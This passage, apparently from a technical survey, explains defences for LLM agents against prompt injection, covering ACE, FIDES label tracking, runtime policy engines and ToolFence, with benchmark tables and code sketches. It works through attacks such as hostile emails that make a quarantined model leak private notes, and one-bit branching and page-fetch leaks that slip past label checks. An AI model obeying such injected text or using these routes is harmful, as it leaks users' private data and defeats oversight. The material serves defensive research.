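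The third phase runs the plan, and no model reads the app outputs to decide what happens next. An orchestrator starts a "plan worker", a container that runs the program but cannot open files or call apps itself. When the program reaches an app call, the plan worker sends a request to the orchestrator and waits. The orchestrator checks the arguments against the schema and starts a separate container for the app, with only the privileges the app needs. It checks the type of the output before passing it back. If an app runs too long, the orchestrator stops it and reports the failure to the plan worker.

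ACE handles one request at a time, and Li and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. Conversations would be harder to protect because earlier answers contain text from apps, so a planner that read them would no longer be working from trusted text alone.

### How a hostile fare becomes a type error

Li and colleagues tested ACE with the three attacks they had used on IsolateGPT. In the hijacking attack, QuickRide returned an instruction to report $54 for QuickRide and $85 for MetroHail, and IsolateGPT reported those figures.

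ACE's plan requires a fare from QuickRide, so when the app returns a sentence, which has the wrong type, the check on its output produces an error. The user sees a MetroHail fare of 51.4 and the word "TypeError" where QuickRide's fare should be. QuickRide's false warning about drug distribution also fails, because no model reads it and decides whether to continue. The third attack, through QuickRide's description, fails because the abstract planner never sees the description and the matching model considers each app separately.

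A type check can reject a sentence but cannot detect a false number. QuickRide could return 20 when it intends to charge 60, and the plan would show the false fare beside MetroHail's accurate one. If the plan had asked each company for a description of its service, the hostile sentence would have passed as valid text and appeared in the answer, though it still could not have changed the other calls. If an app uses a model internally to summarise text, a hostile document could also make that model write a misleading summary.

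### What ACE's tests measured

Li and colleagues first released ACE in April 2025 and tested it with models from 2024 and 2025. On the 1,054 cases of the InjecAgent benchmark, no attacker app ran with any model, but utility varied much more between models. They counted a case as successful if ACE ran the app that the user's task required, and they separated failures to match that app from errors during execution.

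| Model | Expected app matched | Ran without error once matched | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o combined with o3-mini | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |

ACE achieved almost the same utility with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen, but its failures had different causes. With Claude, it failed to match the expected app in about a third of cases, while with Qwen it usually found the app but the program then often failed with an error. Failed matches are a particular risk in this design because the abstract planner must predict what kinds of app are available.

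For comparison, Li and colleagues tried StruQ, which trains a model to distinguish marked instructions from marked data. Attacks on a StruQ-trained version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, succeeded 7% of the time. The comparison is loose because the underlying models differ, but it shows the advantage of using a plan that hostile text cannot change over only training a model to resist such text.

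On Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's app 3 times in 2,000 trials, and its utility was at least 86% with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues do not count the three calls as security violations. In one case, the user asked about the risks and returns of investing in a new sector. The abstract planner invented an app for analysing market data, and the concrete planner matched it to the attacker's MarketAnalysisTool, whose description fitted the task. The injected text did not affect this choice.

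That reasoning is sound for a test of prompt injection. But ACE assumes that installed apps may be malicious, and the three calls show that a plausible description can be enough to get an attacker's app into a plan.

Neither benchmark checks whether the outputs are correct. Both use simulated apps and count a case as secure if the attacker's app does not run. An attack that changed a fare or rewrote the body of a planned email would not affect either score. The perfect result on InjecAgent is therefore good evidence that injected text cannot add a call to an ACE plan, but it does not show whether injected text can change the values inside the planned calls.

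A third benchmark, LangChain's Tool Usage suite, does check the final answer and the state of the simulated environment, but it contains no attacks. With GPT-4.1, ACE completed 95% of the tasks that involve typing a word by calling a single tool once per letter, 80% of those that provide a separate tool for each of the 26 letters, and 85.7% of those that involve using 17 tools to answer questions from a small database. With the combination of GPT-4o and o3-mini, it completed 66.7% of the database tasks. Li and colleagues also put a description of each environment in the trusted context field, so the planner had more information than the request alone. None of the three benchmarks measures how often ACE gives correct answers while under attack.

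### A corrupted answer inside a planned call

A quarantined model's answer can do more harm than giving a false fare. If the plan sends that answer to someone outside, the model can leak whatever it has read, even though it has no tools. The dual-model pattern wrongly assumes that having no tools makes the model harmless.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, demonstrates the leak with a small example called Untagged Dual LLM. A user, Alice, has private notes, and an attacker sends her an email. The plan has four steps:

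1. Read Alice's notes.
2. Read the email.
3. Give both to the quarantined model and ask for a reply to the email.
4. Send the reply to the person who wrote the email.

When the quarantined model works as intended, its reply depends only on the email. But the attacker's email contains an instruction to quote the notes, and the model includes them in its reply. The system then sends the reply as planned. The calls, their order and the recipient all match the plan, so a check that compares the calls with the plan finds nothing wrong.

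Willison's three ingredients are all present here, although no single model has all of them. The quarantined model has the private data and the hostile text, and the plan provides a way to send data out. In the running example, the same thing could happen if the user asked the assistant to answer a stranger's email using a file on the drive.

Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. Intended disclosure therefore does not count as a fault. If Alice wants her calendar sent to anyone who requests a meeting, the reference agent also sends it, so an injection that obtains the calendar causes no additional leak.

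Untagged Dual LLM fails this test. The attacker receives different replies to the same hostile email for two different sets of notes. The reference agent would send the same reply for both sets, whatever email the attacker sent. Dongol proved the result in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses how the quarantined model turns its inputs into an answer. It shows that the architecture permits the leak, but does not estimate how often a real model would quote the notes.

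In this example, the quarantined model did not need the notes, and if it had read only the email, it could not have quoted them. A planner can often avoid the problem by never giving private data and untrusted text to the same quarantined model. When the reply depends on private data, a quarantined model can extract the requested date from the email, and ordinary code can then check the calendar and fill in a fixed sentence saying whether the user is free. An attacker can still choose the date and learn whether the user is free then, but a reply to a genuine meeting request would reveal the same information.

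### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete

A fixed plan also limits what the agent can do for its user, because the planner has to know in advance which calls the task needs. Costa and colleagues make this limit precise by dividing tasks into data-independent and data-dependent ones. They define a task by the user's request, the available tools and a set D of possible states of the data. For each state d in D, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final response, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if

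∩ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

In words, at least one sequence works whatever the data are. If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent, and the planner needs to see some tool results to complete it. The definition fits planners that use variables only if a call that passes the variable x counts as the same call whatever x contains.

Sending today's schedule to the boss is then data-independent, because the assistant reads the calendar into a variable and emails the variable's contents however many meetings it lists. A planner that sees only variable names can plan this task.

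The task "Do today's to-do items" is data-dependent. The list might contain "move the dentist to Thursday" on Monday, which needs a calendar change, and "pay the electrician" on Tuesday, which needs a payment. No single sequence of calls works for both days. The planner cannot choose between the calendar tool and the payment tool while the list stays hidden in a variable, but letting it read the list allows anyone who can add an item to propose an action.

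### Replanning, typed answers and narrower tasks

Del Rosario and colleagues consider a fixed plan's rigidity good for security and predictability, but a fault when the plan is wrong and the agent cannot replace it. One solution is a replanning loop, which lets the agent respond to a failed call by trying another tool or changing the later steps. The planner can consider the failure in light of the whole task, whereas an agent that plans one step at a time may keep repeating the failed call.

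Whether replanning is safe depends on what the planner reads first. If it reads a tool's raw output, a hostile email can influence every later call, as it could in an undivided agent. The orchestrator could instead send only an error code from a fixed list, such as "the second call timed out". An attacker can't put instructions in the code, and the planner can still use it to choose a different tool. But the planner can't use it to plan steps that depend on what the data contains, such as the items on a to-do list.

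The planner can safely read the list directly if only the user can write to it. The assistant first fetches the list, then plans from it as though the user had typed the items into the request. Fewer sources meet this condition than one might expect, because many that look private accept contributions from outside. Dongol, for example, says an agent should not trust a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. The same applies to a to-do list that a mail program fills from incoming messages.

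If strangers can write to the list, a quarantined model can read it and return typed answers. Costa and colleagues use constrained decoding to make those answers fit a schema. For each item, the model might have to choose between "calendar" and "other" and, for a calendar item, supply a date and time. The planner writes a program in advance that adds the calendar items to the calendar and shows the rest to the user. A hostile item can still cause an appointment to be created at the wrong time, but it cannot obtain the salary file because the program never opens the drive.

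A program with loops and conditions can thus complete some data-dependent tasks that no fixed sequence of calls could, but only for the kinds of item the planner anticipated. A hostile item can also trigger each new kind of action the program supports, so adding payments would be much riskier than adding reminders. If the program lets an item supply the body of an email, the item's author can decide what the email says, much as with the hostile calendar invitation.

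The remaining option is to give the agent a narrower task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour this and apply their patterns to ten specific applications instead of one general assistant. For a customer-service chatbot, they use the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern and code-then-execute. In the running example, the designer could limit the assistant to copying dated to-do items into the calendar and leave the user to pay the electrician.

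## Tracking data as it moves between connectors

A fixed plan prevents a stranger's email from adding a tool call, but it does not control the values passed in the planned calls. In Dongol's example, the agent answered an attacker's email with a planned reply that contained the user's private notes, and the call looked normal. To catch that leak, the application has to track where the text of the reply came from.

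Information-flow control tracks data between connectors by giving every piece of data a label that records how far it is trusted and who may see it. When the agent combines data, the orchestrator computes a label for the result. Before a call runs, the policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, checks the labels against a set of rules.

### Labels, ordering and joins

The simplest label has two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). A stranger's email is (U, L), because anyone could have written it and its sender already knows what it says. A salary file that only the payroll department can edit is (T, H).

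The relation ⊑, read as "may flow into", orders the labels. L ⊑ H holds because public data may go into a secret report, but secret data may not go into a public one. T ⊑ U holds because trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required. Untrusted ranks above trusted because a higher label means more restrictions on where data may flow. For a full label, the ordering must hold for both parts, so data labelled (T, L) may flow anywhere, while data labelled (U, H) may flow only to places that accept untrusted, secret data.

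The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that both may flow into. If a model summarises the stranger's email together with the salary file, the summary gets the label

(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H).

The email's author may have influenced the summary, and the summary may contain salaries. Neither source had both problems by itself. Two of Willison's three conditions for data theft, untrusted content and private data, are now present, and an attacker needs only the third, a way to send the data out.

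Two levels of secrecy are crude for an office, where people keep a document from some colleagues and share it with others. A confidentiality label can instead be the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract. For a text that draws on both documents, the join is

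{Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Ana is not allowed to see the contract and Dev is not allowed to see the budget, so neither may read a text that combines the two. If two documents have no permitted reader in common, nobody may read the combination. Integrity labels can work the same way with sets of possible writers, except that the join is the union, because anyone who could have written to either document could have influenced the result.

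Labels ordered and joined in this way form a mathematical structure called a lattice, which Dorothy Denning applied to secure information flow in 1976. A join never moves down the ordering, which makes the method safe but also causes most of its practical problems.

### How FIDES uses the labels

FIDES (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out labeled trusted and public. Each tool adapter labels the data it returns, either as a whole or field by field, so an email can have a trusted time stamp and an untrusted body.

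Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. The answer gets the join of the labels of everything in the context. A tool result gets

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels(arguments) ⊔ labels(stored data the tool may read).

Whatever the tool writes also gets this label. A calendar entry containing a stranger's words would therefore remain untrusted when another compartment reads it, as long as the adapter records the label, because an ordinary calendar service has nowhere to store it.

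The policy engine can then apply two rules before a call:

- **Trusted action:** a call with consequences may run only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, are trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. If R is the set of the channel's readers and S the data's permitted readers, the rule is R ⊆ S.

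The permitted-flow rule limits what data a call can give away, but an injection can still cause the call. On its own, the trusted-action rule lets private data leave when a trusted request led to the call, on the assumption that the user intended the release. Enforcing both rules gives the strongest protection but leaves the agent able to do the least.

The basic planner adds every result to the context, so a single email makes the context untrusted, and the agent can take no consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables only when necessary. Before it adds a tool result to the context, it compares the label of each part with the context's current label. If a part would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Everything else stays visible, so the planner can read an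 email's trusted time stamp while the body stays hidden.

The planner can use a variable's contents in two ways. It can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to the context and raises the context's label accordingly, or it can ask a quarantined model a question about the contents and receive the answer in a new variable. The planner can also require the answer to have a particular type, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list.

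Costa and colleagues make that type part of the label. They rank types by how much information each can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email guide a consequential call but refuse a sentence from the same email. This limits the attacker's influence to one bit per answer. Whether that bit is harmless depends on what it decides, since paying an invoice matters more than creating a calendar entry.

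### The stranger's email under FIDES

Suppose the user in the running example asks the assistant to send their manager a summary of today's mail. The inbox contains a project update from a colleague and the stranger's message about the salary file.

1. The context holds only the request, which is trusted and public. The planner calls the inbox tool. Reading mail has no consequences outside the agent, so the policy engine lets the call run.
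2. The mail adapter labels both bodies untrusted. It takes the permitted readers from each message's sender and recipients, which gives {user, colleague} for the update and {user, stranger} for the hostile message.
3. Either body would make the context untrusted, so FIDES stores them as `$BODY1` and `$BODY2`. The planner sees the two names.
4. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise both variables. The result, `$SUMMARY`, is untrusted, and its permitted readers are {user, colleague} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user}.
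5. The planner requests an email to the manager with `$SUMMARY` as the body.

The manager is not among the summary's permitted readers, so the permitted-flow rule would block an email the user explicitly requested. In their tests, Costa and colleagues therefore allowed any email call that satisfied either rule. They also simplified the trusted-action rule so that it checked the decision to make a call and ignored the labels on the call's arguments. The trusted-action rule allows this email because the planner chose the call from the user's request alone.

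The stranger can still damage the summary, for instance by having the quarantined model leave it empty or misreport the colleague's update. The salary file is safe because no call reads it.

Now suppose the planner inspects the two bodies. The context becomes untrusted, and the model obeys the stranger, reading the salary file and requesting an email to the stranger's address. The email violates the permitted-flow rule because the stranger is not allowed to read the file, and it violates the trusted-action rule because the model decided to send it after reading untrusted text. The policy engine refuses the email even though the stranger has completely misled the model. The planner receives a message about the refusal and can continue with the user's task.

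After such an inspection, an attacker can do less but can still influence some actions. The tested policies still allowed an agent with an untrusted context to create a calendar event without participants. They also allowed it to post to a chat channel if every member was entitled to see the contents and the message contained no untrusted link.

Ignoring the labels of arguments is more dangerous for payments. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice and a quarantined model extracts the account number, the simplified rule would approve a transfer to whatever account number appears on the invoice, because the decision to pay is trusted. FIDES can also enforce a stricter rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted message text. The account number would then have to come from the user or from a source that outsiders cannot edit.

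### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks. They used GPT-4o for most experiments and repeated the utility tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. All the attacks used one method, a planted message that tells the agent exactly which tools to call.

With the policy checks off and GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either planner.

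The zero comes from a manual review, in which the researchers ruled out three successful attacks that AgentDojo's scoring had recorded against FIDES with the checks on. Across their experiments, they discounted three kinds of case: attempts that AgentDojo counted although the policy engine had blocked the call, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the agent's text. For example, one planted message in the travel tasks makes the agent recommend a particular place to the user. FIDES does not prevent this, but it keeps the untrusted label on the text, and an application could show that label to the user.

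The basic planner also scored zero with the checks on, so the checks, not the variables, provided the protection. The variables are meant to preserve utility. The following averages, calculated from the published results for runs without attacks, show how much utility they preserve across the four AgentDojo environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
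|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

The paper reports that, with the checks on, FIDES completes 50.0% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 41.9% for the basic planner, and 60.8% with o1, compared with 44.4%. It describes these gains as 8% and 16%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, FIDES completed about a fifth more tasks with GPT-4o and over a third more with o1. The 6.3% loss the paper gives for when the checks are off is also in percentage points and applies only to o1. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points.

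Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would instead compare an unprotected agent to FIDES with its checks on. Between those two, utility fell by 34 points with GPT-4o and by 23 with o1. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which fits the o1 result without checks better than these figures.

Part of the loss came from the models struggling with variables. GPT-4o confused variable names and did not consistently use the quarantined model. With the checks on, it completed 41% of the travel tasks with FIDES and 73% with the basic planner. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not reduce the basic planner's completion rate there. The gap was smaller with o1, which completed 68% with FIDES and 75% with the basic planner. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may well handle variables better.

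The policy causes the rest of the loss, which a better model cannot remove. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, so the planner has to see some results. In a typical banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy engine blocks the transfer, as its designers intended. Typed answers might let the agent complete some of these tasks, but the tested planner lacked constrained decoding, which guarantees that answers have the required type.

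### Checking the whole plan before it runs

FIDES checks each call just before the agent makes it. ACE's planner writes a complete program before any app runs, so ACE can check all the data flows in advance. The orchestrator gives each app a clearance specifying which classes of data it may receive, and the user labels the sensitivity of the request. ACE then uses static analysis, which examines the program without running it, to follow the labels from variable to variable.

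Li and colleagues illustrate the check with a two-line plan:

```
def main():
    data: str = load_bank_details()
    send_email(content=data)
```

The app that loads bank details handles the class "financial", so the variable `data` gets that label. The email app has clearance only for "personal" data. The analysis finds that `data` flows into the email app and rejects the plan before the program loads any bank details. ACE can look for another installed app that does the same job and has the right clearance. If none exists, it stops with an error message.

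An operation inside the plan's own container, such as concatenating two strings, cannot leak anything, so the analysis only joins the labels of its inputs. A call to an app hands data to outside code, so the data's label must be within the app's clearance. The analysis also joins the request's label with the label of every flow, because the planner wrote the program from the request and may have copied private details into it.

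A check before execution avoids half-finished work. An agent that FIDES controls might book a hotel and then be blocked from emailing the confirmation, whereas ACE would reject that plan at the start. But a static check can use only what is known in advance, so in the example everything from the bank app is "financial". FIDES can give each email its own set of permitted readers when the message arrives. It can also supervise an agent that chooses its next call after seeing a result, which ACE cannot analyse because there is no complete program. An application with fixed plans could use both checks.

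f-secure, which Fangzhou Wu, Ethan Cecchetti and Chaowei Xiao published in 2024, is an earlier attempt to combine planning with flow control. A planner writes structured steps from trusted inputs, a rule-based executor handles the untrusted data, and a security monitor keeps that data away from the planner. The design comes with a formal guarantee of integrity. Costa and colleagues object that the implementation still lets untrusted data influence plans through implicit flows, in which data affects what a program does without being copied. Li and colleagues add that f-secure trusts app descriptions and does not protect private data while the apps run. Both criticisms come from researchers who were presenting competing designs.

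### Labels that spread too far

Because a join never lowers a label, long tasks tend to end with data that the agent is barely allowed to use. This happened quickly in the Slack tasks, where the basic planner with GPT-4o completed 93.3% with the checks off and 20.0% with them on.

Dongol adds labels to Alice's agent, which had leaked her notes in a reply, and shows that labels can make an agent useless for its task. The notes are labelled private, as is any answer based on them, and a monitor refuses to send private values out. The proof shows that the notes stay safe whatever the quarantined model does, as long as the attacker cannot see the contents of refused requests. But the monitor also refuses the honest reply, which depends only on the email, so the agent protects the notes by never answering anyone.

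When a model needs both private data and untrusted text, the orchestrator could label the answer more precisely if it could identify which inputs influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and others that looks for a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar answer. The method then regenerates the answer from those messages alone and gives it only their labels. If Alice's notes made no difference to the reply, the new answer would come from the email alone and could be sent.

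RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and others, builds on this idea. It estimates which inputs matter either by having a language model judge or by using the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each token draws on the others. The labels then depend partly on a model's judgement, and a mistake can leave private or hostile data with too low a label. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such decisions can weaken the guarantees.

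A planner can also avoid raising labels unnecessarily. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the untrusted channel names needlessly lowered the context's integrity. Costa and colleagues suggest planners that take labels and policies into account when choosing actions. If the user asks for a password-reset link, for example, such a planner could search only messages from trusted addresses. The planner they tested failed an AgentDojo task of this kind because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

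### Wrong labels at the connector

All these calculations start from the labels that the data connectors attach. If the drive connector marks a stranger's file as trusted, the policy engine will allow the attack even though every later join is correct. A label that is too loose in this way causes no visible failure, whereas one that is too strict is usually discovered when it blocks a legitimate task.

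ACE requires the user to label every source of information, including the request itself. Li and colleagues note that its flow check cannot detect leaks from a source the user has labelled wrongly. Labelling everything is also a lot of work for someone who only wants a file summarised. Connectors can infer some labels instead, as FIDES does when it takes an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. The inferred label can be too strict, since the sender may have shared the same text more widely.

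The AgentDojo results provide little evidence about this problem. The benchmark has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Their labels were therefore based on advance knowledge of where hostile text would appear, which no real connector has.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and stayed hidden in variables, but the dates and amounts were trusted. The attacks do not use the amount field. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. This broke no rule, because the model had seen only trusted values. But in a real account, whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the password change with a transfer.

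A designer who finds the labels too strict may want software to relax them. Costa and colleagues mention the option of running an untrusted document through an injection detector and relabelling it as trusted if it passes. The policy engine would still apply its rules exactly, but it would treat a malicious document that got past the detector as trusted, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as the detector.

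### Leaks through branching

Even with correct labels, an agent can reveal a secret through what it chooses to do. Dongol demonstrates this with an agent whose plan branches on a quarantined model's answer. In outline, the plan is:

```
answer = ask_quarantined_model(notes, email)
if answer == 1:
    send(attacker, 1)
else:
    send(attacker, 0)
```

The notes and the quarantined model's answer are both private. The plan uses the answer to choose which of two public constants to send, so either message passes the check. The attacker uses an email to instruct the quarantined model to answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1. The message that arrives therefore reveals whether the notes contain 1, even though the plan sent no private value.

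The same thing could happen in the running example if the user asks the assistant to check an invitation against a private file and then accept or decline it. The stranger who sent the invitation could instruct the quarantined model to recommend accepting only if the file mentions a merger. The acceptance would be an ordinary message with no confidential text, but the stranger could infer from it that the file mentions a merger.

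FIDES does not aim to stop such leaks. Costa and colleagues show that its label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or computes with but not what its choices reveal. To define it, take one particular sequence of steps and let g be the function that describes how those steps change the stored data. Let d₁ =ₗ d₂ mean that two states of the data look the same to someone who can see only the public parts. Explicit secrecy requires that

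if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

The definition requires that if two states differ only in their secrets, the same steps must leave them looking the same to an outsider. Because it compares only runs with the same steps, it does not detect leaks through the agent's choice of steps. In Dongol's example, the agent's choice between sending 1 and sending 0 leaks the secret, but the definition accepts this because each sequence is harmless by itself.

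A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid every publicly visible call once the agent had read anything secret. They point out that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, settled for the same weaker property.

A two-way branch leaks at most one bit each time it runs, but an attacker who can trigger it ten times with different questions could distinguish 1,024 possible values. Typed answers do not prevent this, because each yes-or-no answer about private data can leak one bit if the policy lets the agent act on it.

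The orchestrator could close this route by labelling choices as well as values. Every call inside a branch would take on the label of the branch's condition, so both constants in the plan above would become private and the monitor would block them from being sent. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to do this, but Dongol's proofs cover only its normal mode. Strict labelling also spreads labels further, because an honest acceptance or refusal would become private along with a manipulated one.

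An agent can leak information by reading a web page as well as by sending a message. In another of Dongol's examples, an injected instruction makes the agent open one of two web pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret. Neither address contains the secret, but the attacker can see which page the agent requested and infer something about the secret from that. If an assistant can fetch web pages, its policy engine therefore has to check those requests as well as outgoing messages.

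## Checking, withdrawing and approving tool calls

Labels record where a value came from, but whether a call should run also depends on other facts, such as who will receive the email, how much money will leave the account, and whether the agent has already read a stranger's message. The policy engine checks these facts at step 3 of the agent loop, after the model proposes a call and before the orchestrator runs it. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user to approve it, and it can also withdraw a tool for the rest of the session.

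OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. For example, the assistant's mail account can send email to anyone, but a policy can restrict the assistant to four recipients.

### What the policy engine receives

Dongol describes a policy engine, under the name "runtime monitor", by a starting state and two functions. In simplified form they are:

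- decide(state, tool, arguments) → (allowed or denied, new state)
- update(state, event) → new state

The orchestrator calls `decide` for each proposed tool call and `update` when something happens that may change later decisions, such as an untrusted email arriving or the user giving new input. The engine therefore receives the history through the state, which can hold the tools still available, the money already spent and the approvals the user has given. It can receive the task the same way if the application loads rules for the current request before the agent starts work. The engine can also take labels as input.

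`decide` uses only the tool, the arguments and the state, so the model's reasons for a call don't affect the decision, even if text from a stranger has led the model to treat a transfer as urgent. This protects the user only if every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the engine, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. Parallel calls also need an order, or two payments could both pass a check meant to allow one.

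A developer could write the same rules into the prompt, but then the model would have to enforce them against text designed to mislead it. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey any instructions inside the marks. Dongol proves that no marking protects against a worst-case model, because for every model that obeys an unmarked instruction, there could be another that obeys the marked version. Real models do better than the worst case, but not by enough. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found in *ToolFence* that spotlighting reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 11.2% with Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba.

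### A small policy for the assistant

The following policy covers the six tools of the running example. It is an illustration in simplified Python.

```
def decide(state, tool, args):
    if tool == "read_inbox":
        return ALLOW
    if tool == "read_drive":
        return ALLOW if inside(args.path, "/Projects/") else DENY
    if tool == "edit_calendar":
        return ALLOW if args.guests == [] else ASK_USER
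    if tool == "send_email":
        people = args.to + args.cc + args.bcc
        return ALLOW if all(p in CONTACTS for p in people) else DENY
    if tool == "pay":
        if args.account not in SAVED_PAYEES or args.amount <= 0:
            return DENY
        if state.paid_today + args.amount > 200:
            return ASK_USER
        return ALLOW
    if tool == "fetch_page":
        return ALLOW if args.url in APPROVED_PAGES else DENY
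    return DENY
```

Suppose the stranger's email has misled the model into requesting the salary file. The file is in a payroll folder, so the engine blocks the request. If someone had copied the file into the projects folder, the engine would still block any attempt to email it to an address outside the contact list.

The email rule has to cover the Cc and Bcc lines as well as the main recipient. The function `inside` has to work out where a path leads, because "/Projects/../Payroll/" begins with the permitted folder but leads to "/Payroll/". The payment rule uses a daily total, which the orchestrator updates after each payment, so that an attacker cannot get around the limit by splitting $2,000 into ten payments of $200. The last line blocks any tool that the policy does not mention.

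On the reach graph, a hostile email still reaches all six operations, but it can now supply far fewer arguments to them. It can make the agent pay $200 to the electricity company or delete a dentist's appointment. It can also make the agent send a project file to the wrong colleague, because every contact is allowed to receive every file in the folder.

An agent restricted to a strict list of permitted pages can still leak a little information. Dongol considers a policy that lets an agent fetch one newsletter and nothing else. An injected instruction tells the model to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page if it is not. The engine refuses any request for the attacker's page, but an attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0. Refusals can leak information in the same way if they appear in an error message or a public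 log, so the engine should not show outsiders what it refused.

### Policies written for one task

According to Dongol's summary, Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces privilege policies over tool names and arguments. The policy above has that form. Its weakness is that it applies the same limits to every request. It allows emails to all contacts when the user has only asked about tomorrow's meetings, and it blocks a reply to a new supplier when the user has explicitly asked for one. Someone also has to write the policy, and *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to AgentSpec, an earlier system that needs a domain expert to write rules for each deployment.

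An application can instead derive the rules from each request before the agent reads anything else. ToolFence does this with a language model, mainly to stop an attack that a list of permitted tools cannot. For example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but a message from an attacker tells the agent to use a different account. The agent then calls the expected tool with the expected amount but the wrong recipient.

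ToolFence handles a request in four stages:

1. An isolated model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools and their argument schemas. It sees no outside content and no descriptions from the tools' suppliers. It writes a set of permissions, each naming a tool, the kind of effect the call has, how often the agent may use it and where each argument must come from.
2. The agent works as usual and proposes calls.
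3. Ordinary code compares each call with the permissions. If one fits, the code reserves a use and the call runs. If an argument violates its rule, the code refuses.
4. If no permission covers the call, a second isolated model reviews it. When that model approves, the engine adds a permission, and the agent must propose the call again so that the ordinary code can check it.

A tool call's arguments can be fixed, derived or free. A fixed argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record. A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular tool, sometimes in a particular field. A free argument, such as the wording of a note, can be anything. For the bill, the amount is fixed at $100 and the recipient is derived from the bill file. A payment to the attacker fails the check because the attacker's account number appears in a different message. Repeating the genuine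 payment also fails, because the permission can be used only once.

In outline, the engine allows a call when

task stage fits ∧ tool and effect match ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0.

Li, Cao and Xiao express this as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as a process advances. Permissions are tokens in one place and tool outputs in another. The code may take a value from a tool output, but the output can never become a permission.

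The check confirms that the account number came from the source the user named, but not that the bill is genuine. If a stranger wrote the bill, the stranger's account number passes the check and the payment goes through.

### How well ToolFence's checks worked

Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. One of the 16 combinations exceeded the model's context window. In the other 15, ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate or tied for it. The table shows the results with Qwen3-max, with utility measured when no attack was present.

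| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ToolFence | Utility, undefended | Utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text planted in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Planted text and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Hostile tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

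The AgentDojo tests included 85 attacks that kept the right tool and changed an argument. A defence that only restricted the choice of tools stopped many of the other attacks but was noticeably weaker against these, while ToolFence kept the success rate of both kinds near zero. CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDojo was zero, but its utility there was 43.1%. On a sample of 200 cases, a run took an average of 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

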